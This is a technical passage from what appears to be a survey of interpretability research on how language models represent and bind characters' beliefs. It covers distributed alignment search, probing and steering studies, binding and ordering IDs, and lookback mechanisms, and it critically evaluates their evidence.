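Exchanging the whole vector replaces everything stored at that position. Distributed alignment search, developed by Atticus Geiger and colleagues, looks for a smaller part of the vector that is enough to change the answer. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) describes how the method works.

The experimenter first decides how many dimensions the subspace should have. Steele and colleagues used eight. The method then rotates the activations into new coordinates, the first eight of which form the candidate subspace. For each pair of stories, it exchanges only those eight numbers, rotates the result back and lets the network finish. With P for the projection onto the subspace, which keeps only the part of a vector that lies in it, the modified vector is:

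h′ = h_original + P(h_donor − h_original)

The rotation is arbitrary at first, so the exchange usually has little effect. Training adjusts the rotation to make the predicted answers more likely, while the network's own weights stay fixed. The experimenter then measures the interchange intervention accuracy on new pairs. Prakash and colleagues use a related method that starts from a fixed set of directions and learns which of them to exchange.

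After finding the subspace, researchers can test it on other questions. Suppose a subspace trained on Anna's beliefs changes the network's answer about her in 95% of cases and its answer about the cup's real colour in 50%. If random subspaces of the same size change either answer in 5% of cases, the transfer is (50 − 5) / (95 − 5) = 50%. This would mean the subspace is not specific to belief.

### Why a successful exchange can mislead

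The search selects whatever subspace best changes the answer, even if the network does not normally use it. Suppose the vector at some token has two entries, a and d. Entry a is +1 when Anna thinks the cup is blue and −1 when she thinks it is red, but later layers do not use it. Entry d is always 0 in ordinary runs, but changing it would affect later layers. The network gets Anna's believed colour from a number m at another token, which is also +1 for blue and −1 for red. It computes m + 1.5d and answers "blue" if the result is positive.

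Exchanging the whole vector (a, d) has no effect, because d is 0 in both stories. But the search may find the diagonal direction, in which a and d are equal. Moving (1, 0) to the donor's position along this diagonal turns it into (0, −1). The network then computes 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 and outputs "red", so the exchange looks successful even though the network never uses d in ordinary runs. A subspace is therefore suspect if exchanging it changes the answer but exchanging the whole vector does not. Prakash and colleagues report results for both kinds of exchange.

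Sutter and colleagues found a more general problem. Distributed alignment search normally uses a rotation, which is a linear map. Nothing in the definition of a successful match between network and algorithm requires this, and some information may be encoded non-linearly. But they proved that if the map can be any reversible function, it can match any network to any algorithm for the task, with perfect accuracy. The proof makes five assumptions:

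1. The possible inputs can be counted, as texts can.
2. Every layer keeps enough information to tell all inputs apart.
3. From every layer, some activations would produce each possible answer.
4. The network has enough layers and units to match the order of the algorithm's steps.
5. The network solves the task.

Roughly, the second assumption means that the map can determine which story the network has read, and therefore what the algorithm would store at that point. The third means that the map can produce activations that lead to whatever answer the algorithm requires. The match is therefore due to the map and is not evidence of how the network reaches its answers.

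Their experiments show that this can happen in practice, even when the fifth assumption is false. They used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The algorithm determines whether the giver is the first or second person named, then picks the other person. With a flexible non-linear map, Sutter and colleagues reached 100% accuracy in untrained language models with random weights. An experimenter with such a map might well "find" Anna's belief in an untrained network too.

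Requiring the map to be linear helps. In a model with 410 million parameters, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in line with the model's performance during training, whereas the most complex map was near-perfect from the start. But the linear maps sometimes outperformed the model, so they may also have supplied part of the solution. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps only where there is reason to think the network encodes the information linearly, and they admit they have no formal justification for preferring them.

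Testing on new names is another safeguard. When Sutter and colleagues trained a non-linear map on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low. Random subspaces give a useful baseline, since they show how often an arbitrary exchange of the same size changes the answer. But no search has optimised them to change the answer, so beating them doesn't rule out a route like the one through d. An untrained network is a stricter comparison, because the experimenter can run the full search on it.

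### Projection ablation

Another safeguard is to remove the subspace from an ordinary run, with no donor:

h′ = h − Ph

If the network needs the subspace to report Anna's belief, it should stop answering "blue" when the subspace is removed. Removing a random subspace of the same size should make little difference. Steele and colleagues ran this test on the subspace that selects between belief and reality. In one model, removing it reduced the accuracy of answers about belief from 95.6% to zero, while removing a random subspace did not reduce accuracy.

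In the two-number example, removing the diagonal direction turns (1, 0) into (0.5, −0.5). The network computes 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 and still answers "blue", so the ablation correctly shows that the network doesn't need this direction. But if the network multiplied d by 3 instead of 1.5, the result would be −0.5 and the ablation would be misleading too, because removing part of a vector can create activations that never normally occur.

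The experimenter should also check what else has changed. If the network can no longer name any colour, the subspace isn't specific to Anna's belief. If nothing changes, the network may still have been using the subspace, because transformers often store the same information in several places, and another copy may be enough.

### Sparse autoencoders

All these methods require the experimenter to know what to look for. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a large set of directions from activations without labels. Barez and colleagues describe the standard version. An encoder converts h into a much longer list of numbers, z, and a decoder tries to rebuild h as a weighted sum of learned directions, Dz. Training minimises:

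‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the absolute values in z, multiplied by λ, which controls how strongly the method favours sparsity. This penalty makes most entries of z zero for any given token. The directions in D have a fixed length, because otherwise the autoencoder could reduce the penalty by halving every entry of z and doubling the length of every direction.

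A feature is one entry of z together with its direction. Researchers work out what a feature represents by looking at the texts in which it is most active. In the running example, they would look for features that are active when a story describes what someone thinks but not when it states the same thing as a fact.

The penalty makes features look weaker than they are. If h has length 3 and lies exactly along one direction, the autoencoder minimises (3 − z)² + λz. For λ = 1, the best value is z = 2.5 instead of 3. Some newer versions avoid this by keeping only a fixed number of the largest entries. Another common failure is that a specific feature replaces a general one. For example, a feature for "thinks" could activate in place of a general belief feature, which would then be inactive in sentences where researchers expect it to be active.

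A list of active features also leaves the binding problem unsolved, because it doesn't show who thinks what. And since a feature is at first only a pattern in the activations, researchers need to steer or remove it to find out whether the network uses it. For a question this specific, Barez and colleagues consider probes and distributed alignment search more direct than sparse autoencoders, which are better suited to discovering features that nobody thought to look for.

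### Which test detects which requirement

Testing each of the five requirements takes different stories. Researchers can rarely control which combinations a large language model has read about in training, but they can test recombination by withholding some combinations when they train a probe or search for a subspace. This shows whether the network represents different people's beliefs in the same format. The other tests change one part of the structure and check that everything else stays the same.

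| Requirement | Story and test | Result if the network meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Recombination | Train a probe or subspace without some pairings, such as Ben with green, and then test it on them. | It works about as well on the withheld pairings as on the others. |
| Insulation | Anna thinks the cup is blue, but it is red. Exchange the colour in her belief for green. | The network says that Anna thinks the cup is green and that it is really red. |
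| Binding | Anna thinks the cup is blue and Ben thinks it is red. Exchange whatever links people to colours with its counterpart from a story in which the beliefs are reversed. | The answers about Anna and Ben swap. |
| Opacity | Anna thinks the cup is blue and the wedding present is green, unaware that they are the same object. Exchange blue for yellow. | The network says that Anna thinks the cup is yellow and the wedding present is green. |
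| Nesting | Ben thinks that Anna thinks the cup is blue. She actually thinks it is green, and it is red. Exchange blue for yellow. | Only the answer about what Ben thinks Anna thinks changes, to yellow. |

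## Decoding characters' beliefs with probes

Before looking for characters' beliefs, researchers used probes to test whether a language model tracks the facts in a story. In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021), Belinda Li, Maxwell Nye and Jacob Andreas decoded the states of objects from a model's activations, and edited these states to change how the model continued the text. But a record of an object's actual state doesn't include what a character still believes about the object if they didn't see it change.

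### Reality and the protagonist's belief

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, looked for both kinds of information in Mistral-7B-Instruct and DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat, two open models with about seven billion parameters. They used BigToM, a set of stories that GPT-4 wrote by filling in templates. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. The story ends by saying either that Noor sees the swap or that she does not. Zhu and colleagues then added a statement about the milk and gave it two labels:

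| Does Noor see the swap? | Statement | True in the story? | Does Noor believe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | The pitcher contains almond milk. | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | The pitcher contains oat milk. | No | No |
| No | The pitcher contains almond milk. | Yes | No |
| No | The pitcher contains oat milk. | No | Yes |

They trained a separate linear probe on the output of each attention head at the last token. One set of probes predicted whether the statement was true in the story, and another whether the protagonist believed it. A third set predicted both labels at once, by choosing among the four possible combinations. The results for the best head in Mistral, averaged over 100 random divisions of the data, were:

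| What the probe predicts | Accuracy | In true-belief stories | In false-belief stories | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the statement is true | 97.8% | 97.7% | 97.8% | 50% |
| Whether the protagonist believes it | 78.3% | 80.7% | 76.2% | 50% |
| Both | 79.0% | 84.0% | 75.3% | 25% |

Many heads carried information about reality, but probes on most heads decoded the protagonist's belief no better than chance. The ten best heads for decoding the protagonist's belief were all in layer 10, and the ten best for reality were in layers 13 to 15.

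The reality label, which Zhu and colleagues call the model's own belief, records only what the narrator says happened. Research on models' own beliefs, such as *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (Mendozza and Søgaard, 2026), uses further criteria for belief, including coherence.

### Steering the two models

When asked directly what the protagonist believed, Mistral chose the right answer in 95% of the true-belief stories but only 33% of the false-belief stories. Zhu and colleagues tried to correct this by steering the most informative heads while the model answered. They steered along directions taken from the probes' weights and used random directions as a control. In the table, "both" is the percentage of scenarios for which the model answered both versions correctly.

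| Steering direction | Mistral: true belief | False belief | Both | DeepSeek: true belief | False belief | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 33 | 31 | 73 | 47 | 37 |
| Random | 97 | 33 | 32 | 72 | 49 | 40 |
| Towards "the protagonist believes it" | 96 | 30 | 29 | 73 | 50 | 42 |
| Away from "it is true" | 84 | 49 | 41 | 65 | 46 | 44 |
| Towards "believed but not true" | 85 | 66 | 58 | 63 | 74 | 38 |

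Steering towards the protagonist's belief made little difference. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the models' much stronger signal about reality may have masked the effect. But steering along the four-way probe's direction for "believed but not true" doubled Mistral's accuracy on false beliefs.

Steering's benefit to DeepSeek is doubtful. The two versions of a scenario have opposite answers, so a model that ignores whether the protagonist noticed the change will get exactly one of them right. Judging by the table, Mistral got exactly one right in 66% of scenarios before steering and 35% afterwards, while DeepSeek's share rose from 46% to 61%. Some of DeepSeek's errors may have been answers in the wrong format, but it seems mainly to have shifted towards giving the outdated answer, whether or not the protagonist had seen the change.

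The direction Zhu and colleagues took from the belief questions also had some effect on other tasks. Applying it while Mistral predicted what the protagonist would do next raised accuracy in the false-belief stories from 30% to 40%. When Mistral had to infer a belief from an action, accuracy rose from 22% to 38% in false-belief stories but fell from 91% to 73% in true-belief ones. On ToMi, a test with differently written stories, false-belief accuracy rose from 63.8% to 71.0%. The steering barely changed Mistral's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (57.5% before and 57.7% after), so it did not make the model better or worse at everything.

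### Model size, tuning and wording

Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, extended the probing to 12 Llama-2 and Pythia models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They used the same stories but trained the probes on the residual stream instead of single heads.

All the models did well on reality, and even the smallest, with only six layers, reached 95%. The information was usually available from the first layers. These results may be due more to the stories than to the models. In the examples that Zhu and colleagues print, the event nearly always spoils something, as when a monkey eats the mangoes, a cat crushes the tomatoes or the flowers wilt. A probe could therefore learn that statements about spoiled things are usually true, without any information about the story. Testing a probe on the statements alone would show how well it can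 do this way.

The protagonist's belief became readable only in the middle layers. Probe accuracy was about 80% for Llama-2 with 13 billion parameters, but only about 60% for Pythia with 12 billion. Bortoletto and colleagues think this is probably because Llama-2 was trained on nearly seven times as much text.

Probe accuracy was also higher for larger models and for models tuned to follow instructions or hold conversations. For Llama-2, tuning improved the best probe's accuracy by 20 points at 7 billion parameters, 11 points at 13 billion and 5 points at 70 billion. The tuned 7-billion model outperformed the untuned 13-billion one. Bortoletto and colleagues fit curves relating accuracy to size, but with only three sizes of Llama-2, these curves are weak evidence about other sizes. Both families date from 2023, so the accuracies are also a poor guide to current models.

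In the early layers, probes for the protagonist's belief did worse than chance. Bortoletto and colleagues found the same when they reproduced the earlier study, whose code had raised every score below 50% to 50%. They attribute the low scores to overfitting, meaning the probes learned accidental patterns in the training stories. For one model, stopping the probes' training after fewer than ten steps brought the scores back to chance.

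Overfitting is less likely to explain the high scores in later layers. Probes trained on shuffled labels stayed at chance. When Bortoletto and colleagues reduced the activations to a small number of dimensions, which made it much harder for the probes to memorise, most of the accuracy remained. For Pythia, however, accuracy on the real labels was too low to differ clearly from accuracy on the shuffled ones.

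They also changed the text in four ways that left the correct answer the same:

- They inserted ten random tokens before the statement.
- They added an irrelevant statement from another story.
- They specified that the statement was about the end of the story.
- They stated the protagonist's initial belief, for example that Noor believes the pitcher contains oat milk.

Only the last change improved accuracy on the protagonist's belief, perhaps because the model no longer had to infer what Noor thought at the start. The other three generally reduced it, including the one about timing, which Bortoletto and colleagues had expected to help. Accuracy on reality stayed high, at around 95% even with the irrelevant statement. If the models had a stable record of what Noor thinks, adding ten random tokens should not make it much harder to decode.

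Bortoletto and colleagues then steered the residual stream along the average difference between a positive and a negative completion of each story, such as a true and a false statement of belief. This worked much better than steering single heads. In the tuned 13-billion-parameter Llama-2, steering raised the share of scenarios with both versions correct from 47% to 91%. The same vectors raised it from 38% to 54% for predicting actions and from 31% to 87% for inferring beliefs from actions.

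They interpret these vectors as the direction for taking another agent's perspective. But the vectors also improved accuracy on control stories in which the event changes nothing relevant, as when a musician starts playing while Noor makes the coffee. Noor's view of the milk can't differ from reality in such a story, so the vectors may contain something more general, such as a tendency to favor statements that fit the text.

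### Beliefs in videos

Written stories usually make explicit what a character notices. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces GridToM, a set of 1,296 short videos with written descriptions, to test models that must also work this out from visual input. In the videos, two coloured triangles move between three rooms. The white triangle enters the red room. The yellow triangle sees this, goes into the green room, and either closes the door or leaves it open. The white triangle then moves to the purple room. If the door is open, the yellow triangle should think the white one is in the purple room. If the door is closed, it should think the white one is still in the red room.

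The true-belief condition matters because a model can get every false-belief question right by always choosing the outdated room. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, nearly always chose that room, whether or not the door was open. With both the video and the text, it got every false-belief question right but only 6.2% of the true-belief questions.

Li and colleagues trained probes on the attention heads of two smaller models, LLaVA-Next-Video and Qwen2-VL. Many heads from the middle layers onwards could separate positive examples from negative ones. But in the false-belief stories, the positive examples showed the scene from the character's viewpoint, with everything beyond the closed door hidden, while the negative examples showed the whole scene. A head could distinguish these by detecting that part of the picture was missing. The probes for nested beliefs (what White thinks Yellow thinks)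 avoid this problem because their examples differ only in whether the stated belief is correct.

Steering along the probes' directions increased the share of scenarios that LLaVA answered correctly in both the true-belief and false-belief versions from 0.8% to 22.0%. Random guessing on two questions with two options each would give 25%. The figures for Qwen2-VL are inconsistent. After steering, it reportedly answered 60.4% of true-belief and 97.4% of false-belief questions correctly. It must then have answered both versions correctly in at least 57.8% of scenarios (60.4 + 97.4 − 100), but the reported figure is 31.2%. The numbers may come from runs with different settings.

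### Belief attribution and understanding what speakers mean

A model with a general representation of other people's mental states might use it for more than questions about beliefs, such as working out what speakers mean beyond their literal words, which linguists call pragmatic reasoning. Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, tested 48 models with up to 72 billion parameters on 22 datasets about mental states and 16 about pragmatic reasoning. Models that did well on one kind of task tended to do well on the other, with a correlation of 0.68. A model's score on mental states also predicted its pragmatic score better than two tests of general language ability did. But a model that is better at reasoning in general would probably do better at both, so the correlation doesn't show that the tasks share anything specific to minds.

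Tsvilodub and colleagues therefore also looked inside the models, using a method from neuroscience. They recorded each unit's activity at the last token of stories that require reasoning about mental states and of control stories that do not, then selected the units whose activity differed most clearly between the two. In one story, Tom leaves his keys in a bowl and Mia moves them to a drawer while he is out. Tsvilodub and colleagues describe their behavioural and causal results together as "suggestive evidence" that the two abilities share components.

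Such sharing would not show how a model represents Tom's belief. A unit qualifies because it is more active on average in one type of story than in another. That difference alone doesn't show whether Tom thinks the keys are in the bowl or the drawer, or whether the belief is his or Mia's.

### Do the probes show who believes what?

Zhu and colleagues conclude that language models can distinguish the belief states of different agents. The four-way probe, which provided their most effective steering direction, doesn't require this. Let s be +1 if Noor sees the swap and −1 if she does not, and let r be +1 if the statement is true in the story and −1 if it is false. Each row of the table about Noor has a different combination of s and r. A linear probe can identify the last row, where Noor believes something false, with the score:

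−s − r

This score is 2 for the last row and 0 or −2 for the others. Similar scores identify the other rows. The probe could therefore be perfectly accurate on a head that encodes only the type of story and whether the statement is true, not what Noor believes.

Steering along this direction might then just push the model towards treating the change as unnoticed. That would make the outdated answer more likely even when Noor saw the swap, which fits the results in both models, where accuracy rose in false-belief stories and fell in true-belief ones. Zhu and colleagues also found that the direction depended mainly on words about the protagonist's desire and first actions, the event, and whether she noticed it. Both a representation of her belief and a signal for the type of story should depend on these words, so this finding fits either interpretation.

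The probe for the protagonist's belief alone is better evidence. Noor believes the statement when s × r = +1, and no weighted sum of s and r gets all four rows right. The best gets three, or 75%, and ordinary training on equal numbers of each row would leave the probe at chance. The best heads averaged about 78%, so they probably contain some information that combines s and r. But this probe's direction is the one that made little difference to the models' answers.

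Even a perfect score would not show that the model links the belief to Noor. The model's input ends with "Belief: The milk pitcher contains almond milk", which doesn't name anyone. The coworker who made the swap presumably believes this, so the label for reality is also the correct label for the coworker's belief. The ToMi stories have the same ambiguity. In one of them, Evelyn leaves the cellar and Owen moves a belt from the bathtub to an envelope. The text ends with "Look for the belt in the bathtub", which Evelyn would do but Owen would not. A model could produce the expected labels with a rule such as "if someone missed the change, use the earlier state", without recording who missed it.

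How the model represents the attitude and the content is also largely untested. All the labels concern what the protagonist believes or would do, never what she doubts or imagines, so the probes can't show that the model has a separate part for believing. The probes only classify statements that the experimenter supplies, so their success could reflect a comparison the model makes when it reads "almond milk" rather than a belief about oat milk that it had already stored for Noor.

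A stricter experiment would use one story about two people, Noor and Ben, in which only Ben sees the swap. The story would end with either "Noor believes the pitcher contains oat milk" or "Ben believes the pitcher contains oat milk". A probe that detected only the type of story would give the same output for both endings, although the correct labels are opposite. The experimenter could then exchange the two names throughout the story and test whether the probe's outputs still match the right person's belief. To show that it decodes the content of the belief, the probe would have to identify the milk before any statement mentions it. Interventions can provide more detail than probes. Steele and colleagues, for instance, distinguish the subspace that holds the believed value from the one that selects between belief and reality.

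## How a language model links a character, an object and its state

A probe can show that a model's activations contain information about a belief without showing that the model links the belief to the right person. To study this link, researchers started with simpler facts, such as who lives where or what is in which box. They changed the activations and checked whether the model then matched people with different places or boxes with different contents.

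### Binding IDs

In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) gave LLaMA-30B, a language model with about 30 billion parameters, short texts such as "Alice lives in the capital city of France", followed by a matching sentence about Bob and Thailand. They then asked the model which city each person lives in. The correct answers were Paris and Bangkok.

Their hypothesis was that the model uses tags. It adds a vector, which they call a binding ID, to the activations at each name and each country, and later looks for the country whose tag matches the tag on the name. If k is the number of the pair, counting from 0, then:

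activation at a name = f(name) + b(k)

activation at a country = g(country) + c(k)

The two tags in a pair don't have to be identical. They only have to fit together, as a key fits a lock.

If the hypothesis is right, swapping the tags on France and Thailand should make the model answer "Bangkok" for Alice and "Paris" for Bob. The model adds each tag to the rest of the activation at the same token, so an experimenter can't observe a tag on its own. But the difference between the two tags, c(1) − c(0), should equal the average activation at countries mentioned second minus the average at countries mentioned first, because the effects of the particular countries cancel out. To swap the tags, Feng and Steinhardt estimated this difference from 500 samples, added it at "France" and subtracted it at "Thailand". They did the same with the names. The table shows how often the model favoured the answer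 that fits the text.

| Tags swapped | Questions about the person mentioned first | Questions about the person mentioned second |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| On the countries | 0% | 3% |
| On the names | 0% | 1% |
| On both | 97% | 99% |

The score compares only the two countries in the text, so 0% means that the model always favoured the other person's country. Swapping both sets of tags restores the original pairs, so accuracy recovers in the last row. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

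Two further experiments support the hypothesis. When Feng and Steinhardt replaced the activations at "France" with those at a country from another text, the model's answer about Alice changed to fit the new country, while its answer about Bob stayed the same. When they altered the model's positional information as if the names had swapped places, the answers hardly changed, so the model wasn't just pairing each name with the nearest country.

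Tags from one subject can work in another. In texts with three people, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the tags with ones they had estimated from other tasks. The model then answered 80% of the questions correctly with tags from a task about fruit and 71% with tags from a task about coloured shapes, compared with 88% for tags from the original task and 31% for random vectors. The pattern was clearer in larger models. In one question-answering task, however, the model used a different method, which Feng and Steinhardt call direct binding.

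### Ordering IDs

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) found in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* that tags differ from one another largely by order of mention. Their texts list seven objects in seven boxes, beginning for example with "The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M", and end with "Box Z contains the". They collected the activations at the box's letter in the final phrase and used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In the middle layers of Llama-2-7B, one of these directions sorted the boxes by when the text had introduced them. They call a box's place in this order its ordering ID.

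They then moved the activation for Box Z along this direction in equal steps. In the example above, the objects after the coffee were a stone, a map, a coat, a string, a watch and some meat. With one to six steps, the model's outputs were "stone", "map", "map", "string", "watch" and "meat". "Map" appeared twice and "coat" was missing because each ordering ID covers a range of values, so an equal step can end in the same range or skip the next one.

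An ordering ID differs from a token's position in the text. When Dai and colleagues put filler phrases such as "I will find out that" before the list, every box moved to a later position, but the boxes' values along the direction didn't depend on the filler's length.

In another control, which matters more for beliefs, they replaced "is in" with wording that leaves each object and box unrelated, such as saying they are scattered around. The ordering IDs of objects and boxes still matched almost as well. An ordering ID therefore shows mainly that the coffee and Box Z both came first, not that one is inside the other. The model has to represent the relation in some other way, and in a belief report the relation includes the attitude.

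Dai and colleagues examined only the activations in the final phrase, so their experiments don't show how the model forms ordering IDs while it reads the list.

### From the story to the answer

Prakash and colleagues traced ordering IDs through a whole story about what two characters believe. They wrote a dataset, CausalToM, in which every story has two characters, two objects and two states. In one story, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee, and neither is aware of what the other does. The correct answer is "beer" when the question is what Bob believes the bottle contains, and "unknown" when it is what he believes the cup contains.

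The dataset has four templates, filled from lists of 103 characters, 21 objects and 23 states. This makes it easy to change one element of a story and leave the rest intact, which is difficult with most existing tests. The main experiments use Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which answered 95% of the questions about such stories correctly. Each experiment uses 80 samples that the model had answered correctly, so the results describe only how it reaches correct answers.

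Prakash and colleagues propose that the model uses a procedure they call a lookback, which works like a cloakroom ticket. The attendant pins one half of a numbered ticket to the coat and gives the other half to the guest, who later uses it to get the coat back. The number corresponds to the *source reference*, the half on the coat to the *address*, the guest's half to the *pointer*, and the coat to the *payload*. In a transformer, the pointer produces an attention query and the address produces a key. If they match, attention copies the payload to the token that holds the pointer.

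For the question "What does Bob believe the bottle contains?", the proposed steps are:

1. The model marks Bob, the bottle and the beer as the first character, object and state, and Carla, the cup and the coffee as the second. The marks on the characters and objects are the source references.
2. At the word "beer", attention gathers copies of the ordering IDs of Bob and the bottle. This token now holds "first character, first object" as an address and "first state" as the payload. Likewise, the word "coffee" holds the second character, object and state.
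3. The words "Bob" and "bottle" in the question receive the same ordering IDs as in the story. Copies of both reach the last token of the prompt, where they form the pointer.
4. In the *binding lookback*, "first character, first object" at the last token matches the address at "beer" and retrieves the payload "first state".
5. In the *answer lookback*, "first state" becomes the new pointer. It matches the copy of "first state" at "beer" and retrieves the word itself.

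Prakash and colleagues point out that a model reads a story without knowing what question it will be asked, so it is useful to store references that can answer many questions instead of working out every possible answer in advance. This helps explain a process that may seem roundabout, since both lookbacks lead to the same word.

### Evidence for the two lookbacks

In the most informative experiment, the experimenters copy the activation at the last token of the donor story into the original story. Suppose the original is the story about Bob's beer and Carla's coffee, and the question is what Carla believes the cup contains. The answer is "coffee". In the donor story, Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea, and Bob then fills the bottle with another drink, so the answer to the same question is "tea".

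When they did this in any of layers 34 to 52, the model answered "beer", which is not the correct answer to either story. As in the example with the coloured cups, this is the answer we would expect if the activation held a pointer, because "first state" refers to tea in the donor story and beer in the original. After layer 56 the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases, because by then the activation contained the drink itself. The answer lookback must therefore happen between layers 52 and 56.

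Beer is the only other drink in the original story, so anything that made "coffee" a less likely answer might have led the model to answer "beer". Prakash and colleagues also tested another model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, on stories with three characters, three objects and three drinks. The results still fitted the hypothesis, even though these stories contain two wrong drinks.

To test the binding lookback, they used a donor prompt with the same two sentences in the opposite order. They replaced the activations at "beer" and "coffee" in the original with those at the same words in the donor. This left both words in place but exchanged their ordering IDs, so "beer" now had the address "second character, second object". When asked about Carla's cup, the model answered "beer". The effect was strongest in layers 33 to 38. The exchange didn't have this effect in earlier layers, as one would expect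 if these tokens held only the words at that stage.

A third experiment changed the source references. The donor introduced the characters and objects in the opposite order. The experimenters copied its activations at the names and containers into the original, while holding the activations at the drinks fixed so that the addresses stayed the same. Carla and the cup now counted as first, and the model again answered "beer", this time in layers 20 to 34. When the experimenters let the activations at the drinks change too, the swap had little effect, as the hypothesis predicts, because the pointer and the address then change together and still match.

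The layers in which each exchange worked give a timetable for Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers:

| Layers | Token | What it holds |
|---|---|---|
| 20–34 | Names and containers in the story | The ordering IDs of the characters and objects |
| 33–38 | Drinks in the story | The ordering IDs of the character, object and drink together |
| 34–52 | Last token | The ordering ID of the correct drink |
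| After 56 | Last token | The correct drink |

Prakash and colleagues also swapped the characters' ordering IDs but left the objects' IDs unchanged. They used questions whose answer was "unknown", such as what Bob believes the cup contains. The swap made Bob count as the second character, which matched the address for the cup, and the model named a drink. Its answer therefore depends on the combination of character and object, as binding requires. How the model arrives at "unknown" is less clear. The pseudocode that Prakash and colleagues give for stories of this kind has no step for a pointer that matches no address.

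The experiments gave similar results in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, although the experimenters exchanged only whole activations in these two models, not subspaces. Most of the other models they tried were not accurate enough to study. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, answered 72% of the questions correctly when the characters were unaware of each other and 31% when the story specified who could see whom.

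Prakash and colleagues also tried some of the exchanges on BigToM, the set of stories that includes Noor and her milk. In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the layers involved were similar to those for CausalToM, with the pointer in layers 33 to 51 and the answer after layer 59. But the subspaces that held this information were very different, and the researchers don't know why. In a BigToM story like Noor's, the first state (oat milk) is also the outdated one, an ambiguity that CausalToM avoids. So when a pointer from another story changes the answer from "almond milk" to "oat milk", the pointer could refer to either the first state or the state before the change.

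### When one character can see the other

Some CausalToM stories add that Bob can observe Carla's actions but she can't observe his. The answer to "What does Bob believe the cup contains?" then becomes "coffee", although he never touched the cup.

Prakash and colleagues propose that the model uses a third lookback here. It creates a *visibility ID* at the sentence that specifies who can see whom. One copy of this ID stays at that sentence as an address, and another goes to the question's tokens as a pointer. The model then uses the pointer to retrieve a payload from the visibility sentence, which lets it take account of what Carla did when it answers a question about Bob.

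To test this, they used original stories in which the character in the question can't see the other's actions and donor stories in which the character can. They then recorded in which layers an exchange changed the answer from "unknown" to the correct drink:

| Tokens exchanged | Layers in which the answer changed |
|---|---|
| Visibility sentences | 10–23 |
| Question and answer prompt | After 31 |
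| Both | 10 onwards |

Between layers 24 and 31, exchanging only the visibility sentences or only the question doesn't work. The proposed explanation is that the model has already copied an address to the visibility sentences and a pointer to the question, but hasn't yet used them. Changing just one leaves an address and a pointer that don't match. After layer 31, the payload has arrived at the question, so changing the question is enough.

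This is weaker evidence than the experiment that produced "beer". Exchanging both groups of tokens replaces everything after the story, so it should work no matter how the information gets from one group to the other. The gap is more informative, but a model without pointers could also produce one if it moved the information gradually over several layers, because halfway through, neither group would hold enough of it to change the answer.

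It is also unclear what the payload contains. Prakash and colleagues suspect that it includes the ordering ID of the character being watched. The model could use that ID, "second character", to look up Carla's drink when the question is about Bob. They tested this by preventing the second visibility sentence from attending to earlier sentences. The interchange interventions then worked less often, which suggests that the model normally needs information carried from the earlier text into that sentence. But the test doesn't show what that information is. The payload could be Carla's ordering ID, a copy of what she did, or just a signal that Bob has seen everything, and all three lead to the same answers in a story with two characters.

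A third character would help separate these possibilities. If Bob can see Carla but not Dan, a signal that he has seen everything would lead to wrong answers about Dan's drink. None of the three models could reliably answer questions about three characters when the story specified who could see whom, so Prakash and colleagues ran their three-character experiments only on stories without this information.

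### Longer lists

When there are only two characters, one is first and the other is last. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) show that models handle the middle of a list differently from its ends. They studied nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, using lists of up to 20 groups of items.

A short example shows how they separated the possible mechanisms. The original text is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea", and the question is what Tim loves. In the donor, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. The experimenter copies the activation at the last token from the donor to the original. The model's answer then depends on what that activation contains:

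| Content of the copied activation | Answer in the original |
|---|---|
| The position of the pair ("second") | Jam |
| The name in the question ("Ann") | Ale |
| A direct pointer to the donor's answer ("pie") | Pie |
| Nothing relevant | Tea |

Gur-Arieh and colleagues call the first three mechanisms positional, lexical and reflexive. Ordering IDs belong to the positional mechanism. Some questions require the reflexive mechanism. In "Tim loves tea", "Tim" comes first, and a transformer can only attend backwards, so the activation at "Tim" can't contain anything about tea. The model therefore can't answer "Who loves tea?" by searching for a name with "tea" stored beside it. It first has to get a pointer to "Tim" from somewhere else.

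To check that this was a pointer and not the answer itself, they used donor texts whose answer, such as "cod", didn't appear in the original text. Copying the activation at the layer before retrieval didn't make the model output "cod", because the original text contained no cod for the pointer to refer to. Copying the activation one layer later did produce "cod".

With 20 groups, the positional mechanism determined the answer almost alone at the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of the answers of Gemma-2-2B, the smallest model. Many other answers came from groups near the one it pointed to, as if the model had a rough idea of the position but not an exact one. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe this with a formula for the score of each group i:

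score(i) = w₁ · N(i; p, σ²) + w₂ · [i = l] + w₃ · [i = r]

Here p, l and r are the groups indicated by position, name and direct pointer. N is a bell curve centred on p, and its width σ is greatest for groups in the middle. Square brackets equal 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. The weights w₂ and w₃ can vary with the group. The formula's predicted probabilities had an average similarity of 0.95 to those of Gemma-2-2B, where 1 means identical. A formula that used only an exact position scored 0.44, worse than assuming that every group is equally likely (0.50).

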